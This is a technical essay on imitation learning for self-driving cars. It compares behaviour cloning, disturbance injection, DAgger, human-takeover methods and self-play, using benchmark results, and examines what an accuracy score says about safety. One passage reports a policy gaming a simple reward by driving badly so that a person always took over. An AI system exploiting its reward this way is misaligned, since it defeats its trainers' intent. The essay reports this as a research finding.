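In their 2019 study of behaviour cloning, Codevilla and colleagues tested the first three changes with the NoCrash benchmark. Their scripted expert drove only in Town01, which has 2.9 kilometres of road, in four kinds of weather. The tests added Town02, with 1.4 kilometres of road, and two new kinds of weather. A trip succeeded if the car reached its goal in time without a serious collision. The table gives the success rates of a policy trained on ten hours of driving.

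| Traffic | Town01, familiar weather | Town01, new weather | Town02, familiar weather | Town02, new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% | 66% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 77% | 49% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 47% | 23% | 24% |

Changing only the weather made little difference, but the new weather was similar to that in the demonstrations. The test conditions were a sunset after rain and a sunset with light rain, and the demonstrations already included a clear sunset, heavy rain and wet roads. The result gives no information about driving in fog, in snow or at night.

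The new town mattered much more. Codevilla and colleagues write that success on empty streets fell by only 7 points in new surroundings, but that figure compares the first column with the last. In Town02 with familiar weather, success fell by 31 points. Oddly, success in the new town was higher when the weather was new too, as earlier work had found. Town02's different shadow patterns may be the reason, since they would stand out more under the clear skies of the familiar weather, but nobody tested this.

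Dense traffic had the largest effect, but novelty explains only part of it. The demonstrations already included traffic, with 30 to 70 vehicles and 50 to 100 pedestrians at a time. Heavy traffic is also harder, because it offers more chances to hit something and produces combinations of positions that no recording repeats exactly. In the last column, 37% of the dense-traffic trips ended in a collision with a vehicle and 14% with a pedestrian.

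Running a red light did not end a trip, so the policy achieved the 90% success rate in the table even though it ran most of the lights it came to. On empty streets in Town01, 47% of the lights it crossed were red, and in Town02 with new weather the figure was 64%.

### More hours from the same town

A second policy, trained on 100 hours of driving in Town01, obeyed traffic lights better there, crossing 27% of them on red. In Town02 with new weather, it crossed 78% on red, more than the ten-hour policy. Its success rate on those empty streets was 55%, compared with 91% for the ten-hour policy in the same set of tests. Most of the difference came from timeouts, which rose from 4% of trips to 42%, as expected from the inertia problem.

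Codevilla and colleagues attribute such results to dataset bias, since the extra hours mostly repeated ordinary situations. The policies even reacted better to other cars whose model and colour were common in the recordings. These networks had first learned to classify photographs from a large collection called ImageNet. Without that start, the 100-hour policies had the highest success rates, although they still did worse than the best policies that had it.

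Chance differences between training runs are another reason for caution. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network 12 times, changing only the random seed, and put the variation in its success rate at 23% on empty streets, 26% in regular traffic and 42% in dense traffic. Starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet reduced these figures to 4%, 12% and 38%. The margins of error for the NoCrash results, mostly a few points, don't include this variation because they come from repeating only the tests. Someone who trains one network and sees it do ten points worse in a new town can't tell how much of the drop is due to the town and how much to chance in training.

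### Giving rare actions more weight

Antonelo and colleagues used the same two towns to study cloning from 36 minutes of scripted driving. They presented the study in 2024 and posted it online in October 2026. They trained on only eight of the ten recorded routes.

To measure how common an action is, they placed a small bell curve on every recorded action and added the curves up. With $K$ for the bell curve, $h$ for its width and $N$ for the number of recorded actions $a_j$, the estimated density of an action $a$ and the weight of frame $i$ are

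$$\hat g(a) = \frac{1}{Nh}\sum_{j=1}^{N} K\!\left(\frac{a-a_j}{h}\right), \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\hat g(a_i)}$$

The training program multiplies each frame's loss by its weight. If steady driving is a hundred times as dense as pulling away at a green light, each frame of pulling away counts a hundred times as much as a frame of steady driving. Density times weight is constant, so every part of the action range that the expert used has about the same influence on training.

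| Policy | Route completed, Town01 | Red lights run per km, Town01 | Route completed, Town02 | Red lights run per km, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 83% | 0.39 | 53% | 3.08 |
| Weighted | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The improvement in the unseen town is large, but the test was narrow. It included no other vehicles or pedestrians, and the policy's overhead image, drawn from the map, showed Town02 in the same colours and style as Town01, so only the layout was new. Codevilla and colleagues' policy had to find the road in a camera picture, which probably explains much of the difference between its 66% on empty streets in Town02 and the 100% here.

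Kieto reports a similar success, again with help from the map. The policy learned from demonstrations in two small towns with two-lane streets, then drove in an unseen CARLA town with wide, curving roads. It received lane-centre points there too, and the camera images included route markers that the software drew on the road. Kieto watched these drives but did not measure them.

With keyboard data, the width $h$ needs to be chosen carefully. Antonelo, Couto and Möller (2025) set it to 0.2 by trial and error in *Exploring multimodal implicit behavior learning for vehicle navigation in simulated cities*, a follow-up study on the same recordings, because the density estimate is so sensitive to it. Suppose 86% of a keyboard recording's steering labels are 0, 7% are −0.1 and 7% are 0.1. With a width of 0.2, the bell curves on the zeros spread over the neighbouring values, and a frame labelled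 0.1 gets only 13% more weight than a frame labelled 0. With a width of 0.02, it gets about 12 times as much. People, unlike scripts, also press the wrong key by accident, and the weighting amplifies these rare mistakes because the program has no way to distinguish them from rare but necessary actions.

### Driving in new towns from a camera

The best recent evidence on driving in new road layouts from camera images comes from reinforcement learning. In *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) trained driving policies in two CARLA towns and tested them on six routes in each of two others, Town03 and Town04. The weather never changed and there was no other traffic. They trained each method five times.

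The basic method succeeded on 5% of drives in Town03 and 33% in Town04. Randomly changing the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the training images raised these rates to 30% and 80%. The best method reached 37% and 86% without these image changes, by learning to predict the content of future images and to ignore features that identify the training town. The test was meant to isolate road layout, so the size of the gain from altered images is surprising. But new towns also have new buildings and surfaces, so layout and appearance are hard to separate when the input is a picture.

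The average success rates hide large differences between routes. In Town03, the policies trained on altered images succeeded on 98% of drives on one route, 74% on another and none on the other four. The best method's success rate ranged from 23% to 69% across all six routes. Almost none of the failures involved a collision, because the streets were empty and a drive ended soon after the car left the road or its lane. Khanzada and Kwon published no success rates for the training towns, so readers can't tell how much performance fell outside them. The policies also received no directions, so at some junctions they had no information about which way to go.

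### Changing one thing at a time

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) separates causes more clearly. It uses 100 pairs of short CARLA routes, each pair with the same location and traffic but one thing changed in the second route. Across seven learned driving models, the success rate fell on the changed routes by an average of 22.8% of its original value. The success rate of a rule-based expert with full access to the simulation fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so the changed routes could still be completed.

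For the four strongest models, the drop in a combined score depended on how the car had to respond. The score fell by about 7% when a familiar reason to slow down looked different, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. It fell by 34% when the car had to steer around something unfamiliar, and by 54% when it needed a manoeuvre rare in the demonstrations, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. Objects that required no reaction reduced performance the least.

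Some of the failures showed that models relied on shortcut cues. One model, PlanT 2.0, has no camera and instead receives the exact position of every object. It scored 100 at steering around roadworks, but 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. The model had learned to react to the cones but not to the sign blocking its lane. All four models also drove into a wall across the road. In most versions of the test, the wall carried a photograph of a street. TransFuser++ hit it even though the model had a laser scanner that could measure the distance to the wall.

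A policy's weak response to people can go unnoticed even in scenes without unusual objects. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited recorded street scenes to see what changed a policy's plan. When a pedestrian was on the planned path, only 1.9% of the responses were genuine avoidance. Some policies looked safe because they planned to travel only a short distance, and that caution could disappear where traffic moves faster. The tests were open-loop, though, and a policy that replans many times a second might react later.

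### From the simulator to a small car

Moving a policy from a simulator to a physical car changes both what the camera sees and how the vehicle responds. In *Towards Sim2Real Transfer of Autonomy Algorithms using AutoDRIVE Ecosystem*, Samak, Samak and Krovi (2023) tried to keep both changes small. They matched the simulator to the small AutoDRIVE car's field of view and motor delays, and laid out a physical track to look like the simulated one. A network trained on five simulated laps then drove the real car for "several laps" without a major deviation or collision, though the paper doesn't report the exact number of laps or any error figures. The result shows that transfer can work under closely matched conditions and at low speed, since the car's top speed was about 0.26 metres per second.

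In *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer, 2026), a person used a gamepad to drive a miniature car around four routes on a printed mat 3.2 metres long, recording about 32 minutes of driving. The researchers also had a script drive 96 laps in a simulated copy of the mat, and used an image-translation network to make the simulated pictures look like the real camera's.

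| Network | Training data | Routes completed on the real mat |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Real | 3 of 4 |
| Large | Real | 2 of 4 |
| Large | Real and translated simulation | 4 of 4 |

The small network failed on the route with a left turn. The real recordings contained 75 passes through right turns but only 10 through left turns, so the simulated laps may have helped by supplying more left turns. The simulated laps also included deliberate disturbances, and the comparison can't separate these two possible causes. It includes no small network trained on the combined data, and the large network also received sharper images.

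One of their simulator tests does isolate the effect of appearance, because the simulated track and car stayed the same throughout. A policy trained on real images strayed from the route by an average of 28.0 centimetres when it drove in the simulated copy. When the translation network made the simulated images look real, the error fell to 13.1 centimetres.

The detailed measurements from the physical tests come from three runs of the small network. Each lasted just over two minutes at no more than 0.15 metres per second, so the car drove at most 20 metres per run. It was an average of 6.1 centimetres from the route, compared with 4.7 for the human driver. Low speed also hides the effect of delays. In one case out of twenty, the system took more than 119 milliseconds from camera to wheels. The miniature car moves less than two centimetres in 119 milliseconds, but a car at 8 metres per second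 would travel almost a metre.

### Can the policy tell that something is unfamiliar?

A policy that detected an unfamiliar state could slow down or ask for help, but its own confidence is a poor guide to whether a state is unfamiliar. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) describes this problem in networks that predict the paths of other road users. In new conditions, their accuracy collapses, but their forecasts still look plausible and their reported uncertainty doesn't rise.

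One remedy is to watch the errors instead. A forecast of where another car will be in a second can be checked a second later. A standard method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence that these errors have changed. Let $e_t$ be the error at step $t$, $f(e_t)$ its probability density in familiar conditions and $g(e_t)$ its density in unfamiliar ones. The running total is

$$S_t = \max\!\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\right)$$

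and the system raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes a threshold. If each new error is twice as likely in unfamiliar conditions, the total grows by 0.69 a step and passes a threshold of 6 at the ninth step. Errors typical of familiar driving push it back towards zero. A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms.

The weak point is $g$, since nobody knows in advance what errors an unforeseen situation will cause. In *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the detector took an average of 8.2 steps to notice a change when it had the correct $g$, and 12.4 when $g$ was unknown. At ten steps a second and 8 metres per second, a car would travel about ten metres in 12.4 steps. When $g$ was unknown, the detector's ability to separate unfamiliar from familiar cases also fell, from 0.95 to 0.895 on a scale where 0.5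 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Unfamiliar moments are rare, so even a detector with a score of about 0.895 could raise mostly false alarms. It might catch 80% of unfamiliar moments while also flagging 20% of ordinary ones. If one moment in a hundred is unfamiliar, only about one alarm in 26 would be genuine. The paper calls its system ready for deployment because the false-alarm rate stayed stable when $g$ was wrong. That stability is useful, but the rate can still be too high, and stability doesn't remove the delay.

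A more basic problem with this method is that no expert supplies the correct key press while a cloned policy drives, so there is no action error to add up. The policy needs a signal that doesn't depend on labels. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) computes one with two extra networks that take the policy's internal summary of each observation as input. The first has fixed random parameters, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output on familiar observations. A large mismatch between their outputs suggests that the observation is new. But the mismatch will be small if the policy's summary of a wall with a photograph of a street is nearly the same as its summary of a real street.

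Other detectors look for erratic behaviour, such as plans that change sharply from one moment to the next. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that some policies fail while acting consistently, for example by confidently putting an object in the wrong place. It proposes watching the robot for longer and judging whether it is making progress. In driving, this check might not catch a car heading steadily for a wall in time, because the car can appear to be making progress until it crashes.

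*Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts danger from the policy's existing representations of the road and other vehicles. It learns from closed-loop failures which patterns in those representations precede trouble. On Bench2Drive, it separated dangerous frames from safe ones better than the other monitors in the comparison. Because such a monitor learns from examples of failure, someone must first let the policy drive and crash in a simulator, and the monitor may still miss kinds of failure that never occurred there.

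## Training a driver to recover

A monitor can at best stop a car that is in trouble, whereas a policy can learn to drive out of it from examples of recovery or by practising. Side cameras show roughly what an off-centre car would see, but Codevilla and colleagues found in their 2017 study that policies trained with three cameras still weren't robust enough, so they also pushed the car off course while the expert was driving.

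### Disturbing the car

Their program added a false steering signal to the driver's, and the sum steered the car. In one recorded example, the false signal makes the car drift right for about a second. The driver then steers left for a second and a half, and the car recovers. The false signal changes gradually, like a real drift, instead of jumping at random on every frame.

Let $a_t$ be the driver's steering at step $t$ and $n_t$ the disturbance. The car receives $a_t + n_t$, but the label must be $a_t$ alone. Suppose the driver is pressing no key on a straight road and the disturbance is 0.2 to the right. If the recorder saved the value the simulator received, it would label an ordinary view of a straight road with 0.2, and the policy would learn to leave its lane. In a keyboard project, the recorder should take the label after the conversion script runs but before the program adds the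 disturbance.

Correctly recorded labels can still be poor training targets. Frames recorded before the driver reacts show the car drifting with no correction. If the disturbance continues after the driver reacts, the driver has to counter it as well as steer back, so the steering label is larger than the policy will need when nothing is pushing the car. Ending the disturbance early and deleting the frames before the reaction would reduce both errors. A scripted expert does not have this reaction delay. *End-to-End Steering for Autonomous Vehicles via Conditional Imitation Co-Learning* (2024) describes 100 ten-minute CARLA drives in which the autopilot corrected for injected steering noise.

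Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, match the strength of the disturbance to the learner's own mistakes. They record some demonstrations, train a policy, measure how far it departs from the expert, and disturb the next demonstrations by a similar amount. When the expert picks from a list of actions, the program replaces the chosen action with a random alternative with probability $\epsilon$. Over $T$ steps, the best match is

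$$\hat\epsilon = \frac{\text{expected number of steps on which policy and expert disagree}}{T}$$

A policy with 97% accuracy would choose the wrong key on 3% of frames. Scattered wrong keys would have very uneven effects with the parking script. On a straight, the script rounds a single-frame press to zero, but in a bend, one frame without the key resets the steering to zero and the driver has to build it up again. A longer disturbance applied directly to the steering value is easier to control than scattered errors.

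Laskey and colleagues tested the method with four people who taught a robot to reach a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. Each person gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more under each condition. The robot succeeded 49% of the time without disturbances and 79% with disturbances scaled to three times the measured error. At six times the error it succeeded 72% of the time, perhaps because people found such large disturbances hard to handle. The theory behind the method assumes that disturbances don't change how the expert acts, which Laskey and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for people.

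Disturbances address the distribution shift that the policy's own errors cause, but they make the demonstrations rougher and tire the driver more. They cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to inject. Steering noise produces no examples of a car that has stalled at a green light, and it doesn't prepare the policy for a new town.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", lets the learner make its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues give the procedure:

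1. Record the expert driving and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Let the policy drive, and save the observations it meets.
3. Have the expert label each of those observations with the action the expert would take.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and train the next policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

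In the early rounds, the program can give the expert control on a random share of the steps. This prevents a poor first policy from filling the collection with situations that a better policy would never reach.

The guarantee rests on a result about learning from a sequence of changing tests. Let $L_i(\pi)$ be the loss of policy $\pi$ against the expert's labels on the states visited in round $i$, and let $\epsilon_N$ be the lowest average loss that any single policy could achieve over all $N$ rounds. Always training on everything collected so far keeps the average loss close to $\epsilon_N$, with a gap $\gamma_N$ that shrinks to zero as the rounds continue. Leaving out the steps on which the expert drives,

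$$\min_i L_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \epsilon_N + \gamma_N$$

The first inequality holds because the best policy is at least as good as the average one. $L_i(\pi_i)$ measures each policy on the states that it reaches itself, which an ordinary held-out score can't do. Ross and colleagues combine this with their theorem about forgiving tasks, in which $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. After enough rounds, some policy $\hat\pi$ in the sequence satisfies

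$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the drive. If $u$ stays fixed, the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$, whereas the bound for ordinary cloning grows with $T^2$. If a mistake can't be undone, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

The assumptions are strict. The loss must be strongly convex, roughly bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, which suits a linear formula but not a neural network. It must also be at least as large as the right-or-wrong error. The number of rounds must grow roughly as $uT$, even with unlimited drives in each round. For a one-minute drive at ten frames a second with $u = 20$, that is on the order of 12,000 rounds, whereas Ross and colleagues used 20 rounds in their experiments. $\epsilon_N$ is also small only if one policy can match the expert on all the collected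 states. A policy that takes single images as input can't do that if the expert's label depends on how long a key has been down.

The method worked far sooner than the theorem requires. In *Super Tux Kart*, the racing game that Bagnell describes, a person supplied steering labels with an analogue joystick, and each round added about 1,000 labels from one lap. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track.

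A second test, on *Super Mario Bros.*, is closer to keyboard control because the policy chose which of four buttons to press. The expert was a planning program with full access to the game. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so a cloned policy that ended up right against one had no example to follow and stayed there. DAgger recorded these situations as the policy played, and the planner labelled them with the buttons it would have pressed. The best policy trained this way travelled an average of 3,030 units on stages about 4,250 units long.

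The same mechanism should help a car that doesn't restart after stopping. Each time the policy stalls at a green light, the expert adds frames in which the car is stationary and the correct action is to accelerate. Those frames weaken the learned link between being stopped and staying stopped, which additional ordinary demonstrations had not weakened in CARLA.

### Pressing keys that don't move the car

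Step 3 is awkward for a person at a keyboard because the keys have no effect on the car if the person labels while the policy drives. Suppose the car has drifted right and needs a steering value of −0.1. A driver in control of the car would hold "left" for a quarter of a second, see the car turn and let go. When the car doesn't respond, the driver is likely to keep holding the key, and after 1.4 seconds the parking script's label reaches −0.7 instead of the −0.1 the car needs.

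A joystick reduces the problem because its position directly indicates a steering value. With keys, the driver builds up that value over time and judges when to stop by watching the car move. The stored value is also ambiguous during labelling, because the policy sets the car's actual steering.

One alternative is to pause the drive and have the person pick a steering value for each frame. At three seconds a frame, 1,000 labels would take 50 minutes. These labels would also differ from the keyboard taps in the original recording, so the policy would train on two styles of steering. A scripted expert can label every frame immediately, but then the policy learns to imitate the script instead of the person.

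Laskey and colleagues identify two further drawbacks of DAgger, the time spent retraining and the danger of letting a bad policy act. In their test with a simulated humanoid, the policies that DAgger ran to collect data earned over 80% less reward than the expert, while disturbances reduced the expert's reward by only 5%. Crashes in a simulator mainly waste time, but a real car would need someone ready to intervene. DAgger addresses the shift caused by the learner's own actions only on the roads and in the traffic where the learner practises, and the learner still copies whatever the expert does badly.

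### Taking over from the learner

Human takeover restores the missing feedback. The policy drives unless the person holds a button to take control, so the keys move the car whenever the person is supplying labels. The simplest version, HG-DAgger, trains only on the person's actions. Peng and colleagues also use the actions the policy was about to take when the person stepped in, and the long stretches without intervention.

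Their method, proxy value propagation or PVP, trains a network $Q(s,a)$ that gives a value to each action $a$ in each state $s$. At every step of a takeover, the program stores the person's action $a_h$ and the policy's rejected action $a_n$. Training pushes the value of the first towards 1 and of the second towards −1:

$$J_{\text{PV}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a_h)-1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a_n)+1\big)^2\Big]$$

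A second loss spreads these values to states where the person didn't intervene. With $s'$ for the state that follows $s$, it is

$$J_{\text{TD}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)^2\Big]$$

With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99, an action that leads in ten steps to a state whose best action has a value of 1 gets a value of about 0.90. The policy learns to pick the actions with the highest values, and training uses no reward for progress or safety. Takeovers become rarer as the policy improves, so each training batch draws half its examples from them.

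Peng and colleagues found that the policy learned nothing useful when it was given a simpler reward of 1 whenever the person drove, because it could get the most reward by driving so badly that the person always took over.

The table compares methods on the keyboard version of the MetaDrive task. Each method was trained on 50 road scenes and tested on 50 others. Collision counts are again the number of steps in which the car hits something.

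| Driver or method | Steps driven by a person | Total practice steps | Collision count in training | Collision count per test drive | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 30,000 | none | 39 | 0.39 | 97% |
| Behaviour cloning | 30,000 | none | none | 2.17 | 7% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 1.98 | 5% |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 1.46 | 47% |
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 0.90 | 86% |
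| TD3 | none | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 0.47 | 70% |

IWR is a takeover method that also learns from the policy's own driving when the person does not intervene, and TD3 is ordinary reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward. PVP used half as much human driving as cloning and completed about twelve times as many test drives. But ranking the methods by completion alone would hide PVP's collisions. It had more than twice as many as the person and nearly twice as many as TD3, which completed fewer drives.

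HG-DAgger learned from human labels collected during takeovers, in situations the learner had got into, yet it did no better than cloning. Without the loss that spreads values to other states, PVP's completion rate fell to 22%. How a method uses corrections therefore seems to matter as much as having them, although HG-DAgger, IWR and the reduced PVP each have only a single result, with no measure of spread.

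Peng and colleagues also used a keyboard to train a policy in *Grand Theft Auto V*. The policy received laser-style distance readings and the car's position relative to its route, not camera images. It learned the task in 16 minutes and 20,000 practice steps. A person drove for 1,200 of those steps, or 40 seconds at the game's 30 steps a second. TD3 needed 300,000 steps for similar results. Peng and colleagues trained the policy in two scenes and tested it in a third, where they measured the share of the route it completed. This shows how quickly the policy learned to make progress, but not how often it crashed.

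The person has to watch throughout. Peng and colleagues prove a limit on undesired actions during training that depends directly on this attention. Let $\kappa$ be the rate at which the policy does something undesired and the person fails to step in, $\epsilon$ the rate of undesired actions by the person, and $\psi$ the share of steps that the person drives. The expected total of undesired actions, with later ones discounted, is at most

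$$\frac{\kappa + \epsilon\psi}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a missed-intervention rate of one step in a thousand adds at most 0.1 to this total. The limit applies only while the person is supervising, not when the finished policy drives alone.

Takeovers address self-caused shift only until the person loses patience or gets nervous. A cautious person steps in early, so the policy seldom sees how to recover from a very bad position. The method also assumes that the person approves of the driving whenever they do not take over. If they overlook a habit such as following too closely, training does not correct it. Peng and colleagues also warn that poor human driving damages the learning.

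### Sixty years of practice and half an hour of human driving

Reinforcement learning in a fast simulator removes the need for a supervisor, because the policy can crash any number of times without harm. In *self-play*, copies of one policy drive all the cars, so the traffic improves as the policy does. However, the copies may settle on habits that work with each other but not with people. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tests how little human driving data is needed to prevent this.

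They first cloned a policy from 30 minutes of driving logs that Waymo had recorded on real roads, equal to 200 scenes of nine seconds. They then froze this *anchor* and trained a second policy from scratch by self-play. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. A penalty kept the second policy $\pi_\theta$ close to the anchor $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big]$$

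Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the reinforcement-learning loss, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ. If the anchor gives "slow down" 0.9 and "continue" 0.1, the divergence is zero for a policy with the same probabilities and about 1.76 for one with the reverse. The average is taken over observations $o$ from the learner's own driving. The anchor may be unreliable in the strangest of those states, but the reward still penalizes crashes there.

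Training used 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Cornelisse and colleagues then tested the policy in 10,000 new scenes in which all other road users followed their recorded paths. An *at-fault* collision is one that the policy's car caused. SMART is a leading imitation model that also gets some closed-loop training.

| Method and human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without either |
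|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play, 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play, 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play, 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| SMART, 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| SMART, 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Training on half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. It also more than doubled the rate of leaving the road, so the share of fully successful drives hardly changed. The remaining collisions were milder. The share of collisions with a change in speed above 15 miles per hour, where serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

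The policy also drove more like a person. Its score on a standard realism measure, which compares simulated driving with recorded driving, rose from 0.680 to 0.725. The policy trained by pure self-play rushed to its goals in an average of 38 steps, while the anchored policy took 64. The average distance from the recorded human position, measured along the direction of travel, fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres. SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755, but had more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the anchored policy, so driving like a person and avoiding crashes are partly separate abilities.

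The 30 minutes don't include everything that came from people, because the road maps, starting positions and goals in the practice scenes also came from Waymo's recordings. The policy received exact positions of nearby vehicles and roads, and the replayed traffic in the test couldn't react to it. In the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored policies had at-fault rates of 2.1% to 2.8%. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well the results would carry over to real roads.

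Half an hour of data is easy to record, which is encouraging for a keyboard project. But nobody has tested an anchor made from key presses, and the penalty might preserve the tapping along with the good habits. Through practice, the method addresses the shift caused by the driver's own actions. It also addresses unfamiliar traffic, to the extent that self-play generates it. It can't correct a simulator in which tyres grip too well or pedestrians behave unrealistically.

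### Practice without human trajectories

*DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses no human paths as training targets. Researchers at the carmaker Xiaomi used reinforcement learning to train a *teacher* policy from a random start, with exact positions as its input. The teacher practised in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once, on 96 graphics processors for about 21 hours. A second policy, the *student*, then learned from camera images to reproduce the paths the teacher would take.

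People still shaped the training indirectly. Each practice world began from a recorded scene, some traffic replayed its recorded movements, and the teacher's goals were places that the human driver had later reached. Without an anchor, the reward had to define good driving in much more detail than a goal and a crash penalty. For each step it is

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} -p & \text{if a collision or leaving the road ends the drive} \\ b + \dfrac{q_1 q_2 q_3 q_4 q_5 q_6}{110} & \text{if the drive continues} \end{cases}$$

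The penalty $p$ is 1 for a collision and starts from 2 for leaving the road. The bonus $b$ is 0.5 on the step when the car first reaches the goal and 0 on all others. The six scores $q_1$ to $q_6$, each between 0 and 1, measure qualities such as comfort, speeding and keeping to the lane. Because the formula multiplies them, six scores of 0.9 give a product of only 0.53, and a single score of 0 makes the product 0.

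On NAVSIM, the student scored 94.8 out of 100, the same as the human driver, and 95.3 after training on additional simulated scenes. The higher score came from making more progress, 92.5 against the human's 87.5, and not from safer driving. The human scored 100 for both avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable area, while the student scored 99.2 and 99.4. Part of the student also learned to predict the benchmark's sub-scores and used those predictions to choose among 64 possible paths, which gave it an advantage on this test.

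A smaller version of the student scored 93.9 when trained on human paths, 93.6 on the teacher's paths, and 94.4 when the teacher also demonstrated how to reach other goals from the same starting point. The teacher's paths alone were no better than human ones. The gain came from the extra examples, which recordings could not supply because a human driver takes only one route through each scene. The differences are small, and He and colleagues give no margin of error for them.

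The student never practised in a simulator, so like any cloned policy, it can make mistakes that lead it into situations unlike those it was trained on. The teacher had learned to recover, but the student saw the teacher's answers mainly for pictures taken from the human driver's path. Adding the 237,000 simulated scenes helped most when the car started away from the recorded path. On a harder version of the benchmark, the score for the second stage, which starts the car this way, rose from 60.8 to 69.1, while the first-stage score fell slightly. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from real recordings, the improved student had the best overall score of the systems compared, but it completed an average of only 54.5% of each route.

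Xiaomi has also driven a few real cars with a version of the teacher that trained with self-play and used the cars' own object detection. The evidence is a demonstration on one crowded road and includes no collision or intervention rates.

The teacher loses 1 point for a collision, along with any reward it could still have earned, and gains 0.5 for reaching the goal. A person chose these values, and more practice only improves the policy's driving as measured by them. The reward includes no penalty for running a red light. He and colleagues tracked those violations separately and found that the student obeyed traffic lights in 98% to 99% of the harder benchmark's scenes. Taking goals from human drives may have helped, since a driver who waits at a light leaves a goal short of the junction.

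## From an accuracy score to a safety claim

The reward in DriveZero includes a penalty for collisions. An accuracy score includes nothing of the kind, so anyone who argues "this policy predicts the expert's actions with high accuracy, so it drives safely" has to supply the link to safety separately. For a real car, the argument needs five premises:

1. The expert drives safely.
2. The score counts mistakes according to the harm they do.
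3. The states in the held-out recordings resemble those the policy will meet.
4. The simulator behaves like the road.
5. The developer tested enough to support the failure rate claimed.

A claim about driving inside the simulator can do without the fourth.

### Is the expert safe?

Accuracy measures agreement with the expert, so a policy that perfectly copies a driver who follows too closely scores 100%.

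The premise doesn't require a perfect expert. Safety standards for automated cars also compare them with people, and the United Nations rules adopted in 2026 set the level of a "competent and careful human driver". Draft guidance summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats this driver as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. An expert's rare, random slips have little effect on what a network learns from thousands of frames, but habits don't average out. If the expert always brakes late for pedestrians, every relevant label trains the network to brake late.

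The way to check is to give the expert the same closed-loop test as the policy. The parking study did this, and neither human driver hit anything, so the policy's collisions were failures to reproduce safe driving. Better demonstrations of the same kind might not have prevented them.

### Do the mistakes that count most do the most harm?

Accuracy gives a stray key tap on an empty road the same weight as a missed brake press. A high score does limit every kind of mistake on the expert's own path, since at 99.9% accuracy no more than one frame in a thousand can contain a dangerous error. But at that rate, a policy that makes 20 decisions a second would still get 72 wrong in an hour, and any number of those could be dangerous.

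Scenario tests measure harm more directly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines one for a vehicle that cuts into the car's lane. If the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision at the cut-in is above

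$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed, $\beta$ is the car's maximum deceleration (6 metres per second squared for an ordinary car), $\rho$ is the 0.1 seconds the brakes may take to engage, and $\tau$ is the 0.3 seconds they may take to reach full force. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, the limit is 0.94 seconds.

Suppose a keyboard driver meets such a cut-in exactly at the limit and brakes just in time. At 20 frames a second, a policy that presses the brake five frames later travels for another quarter of a second, or 2.1 metres, before braking. It hits the other vehicle with a speed difference of about 18 km/h. If those five frames are its only mistakes in a one-minute recording, its accuracy is 99.6%.

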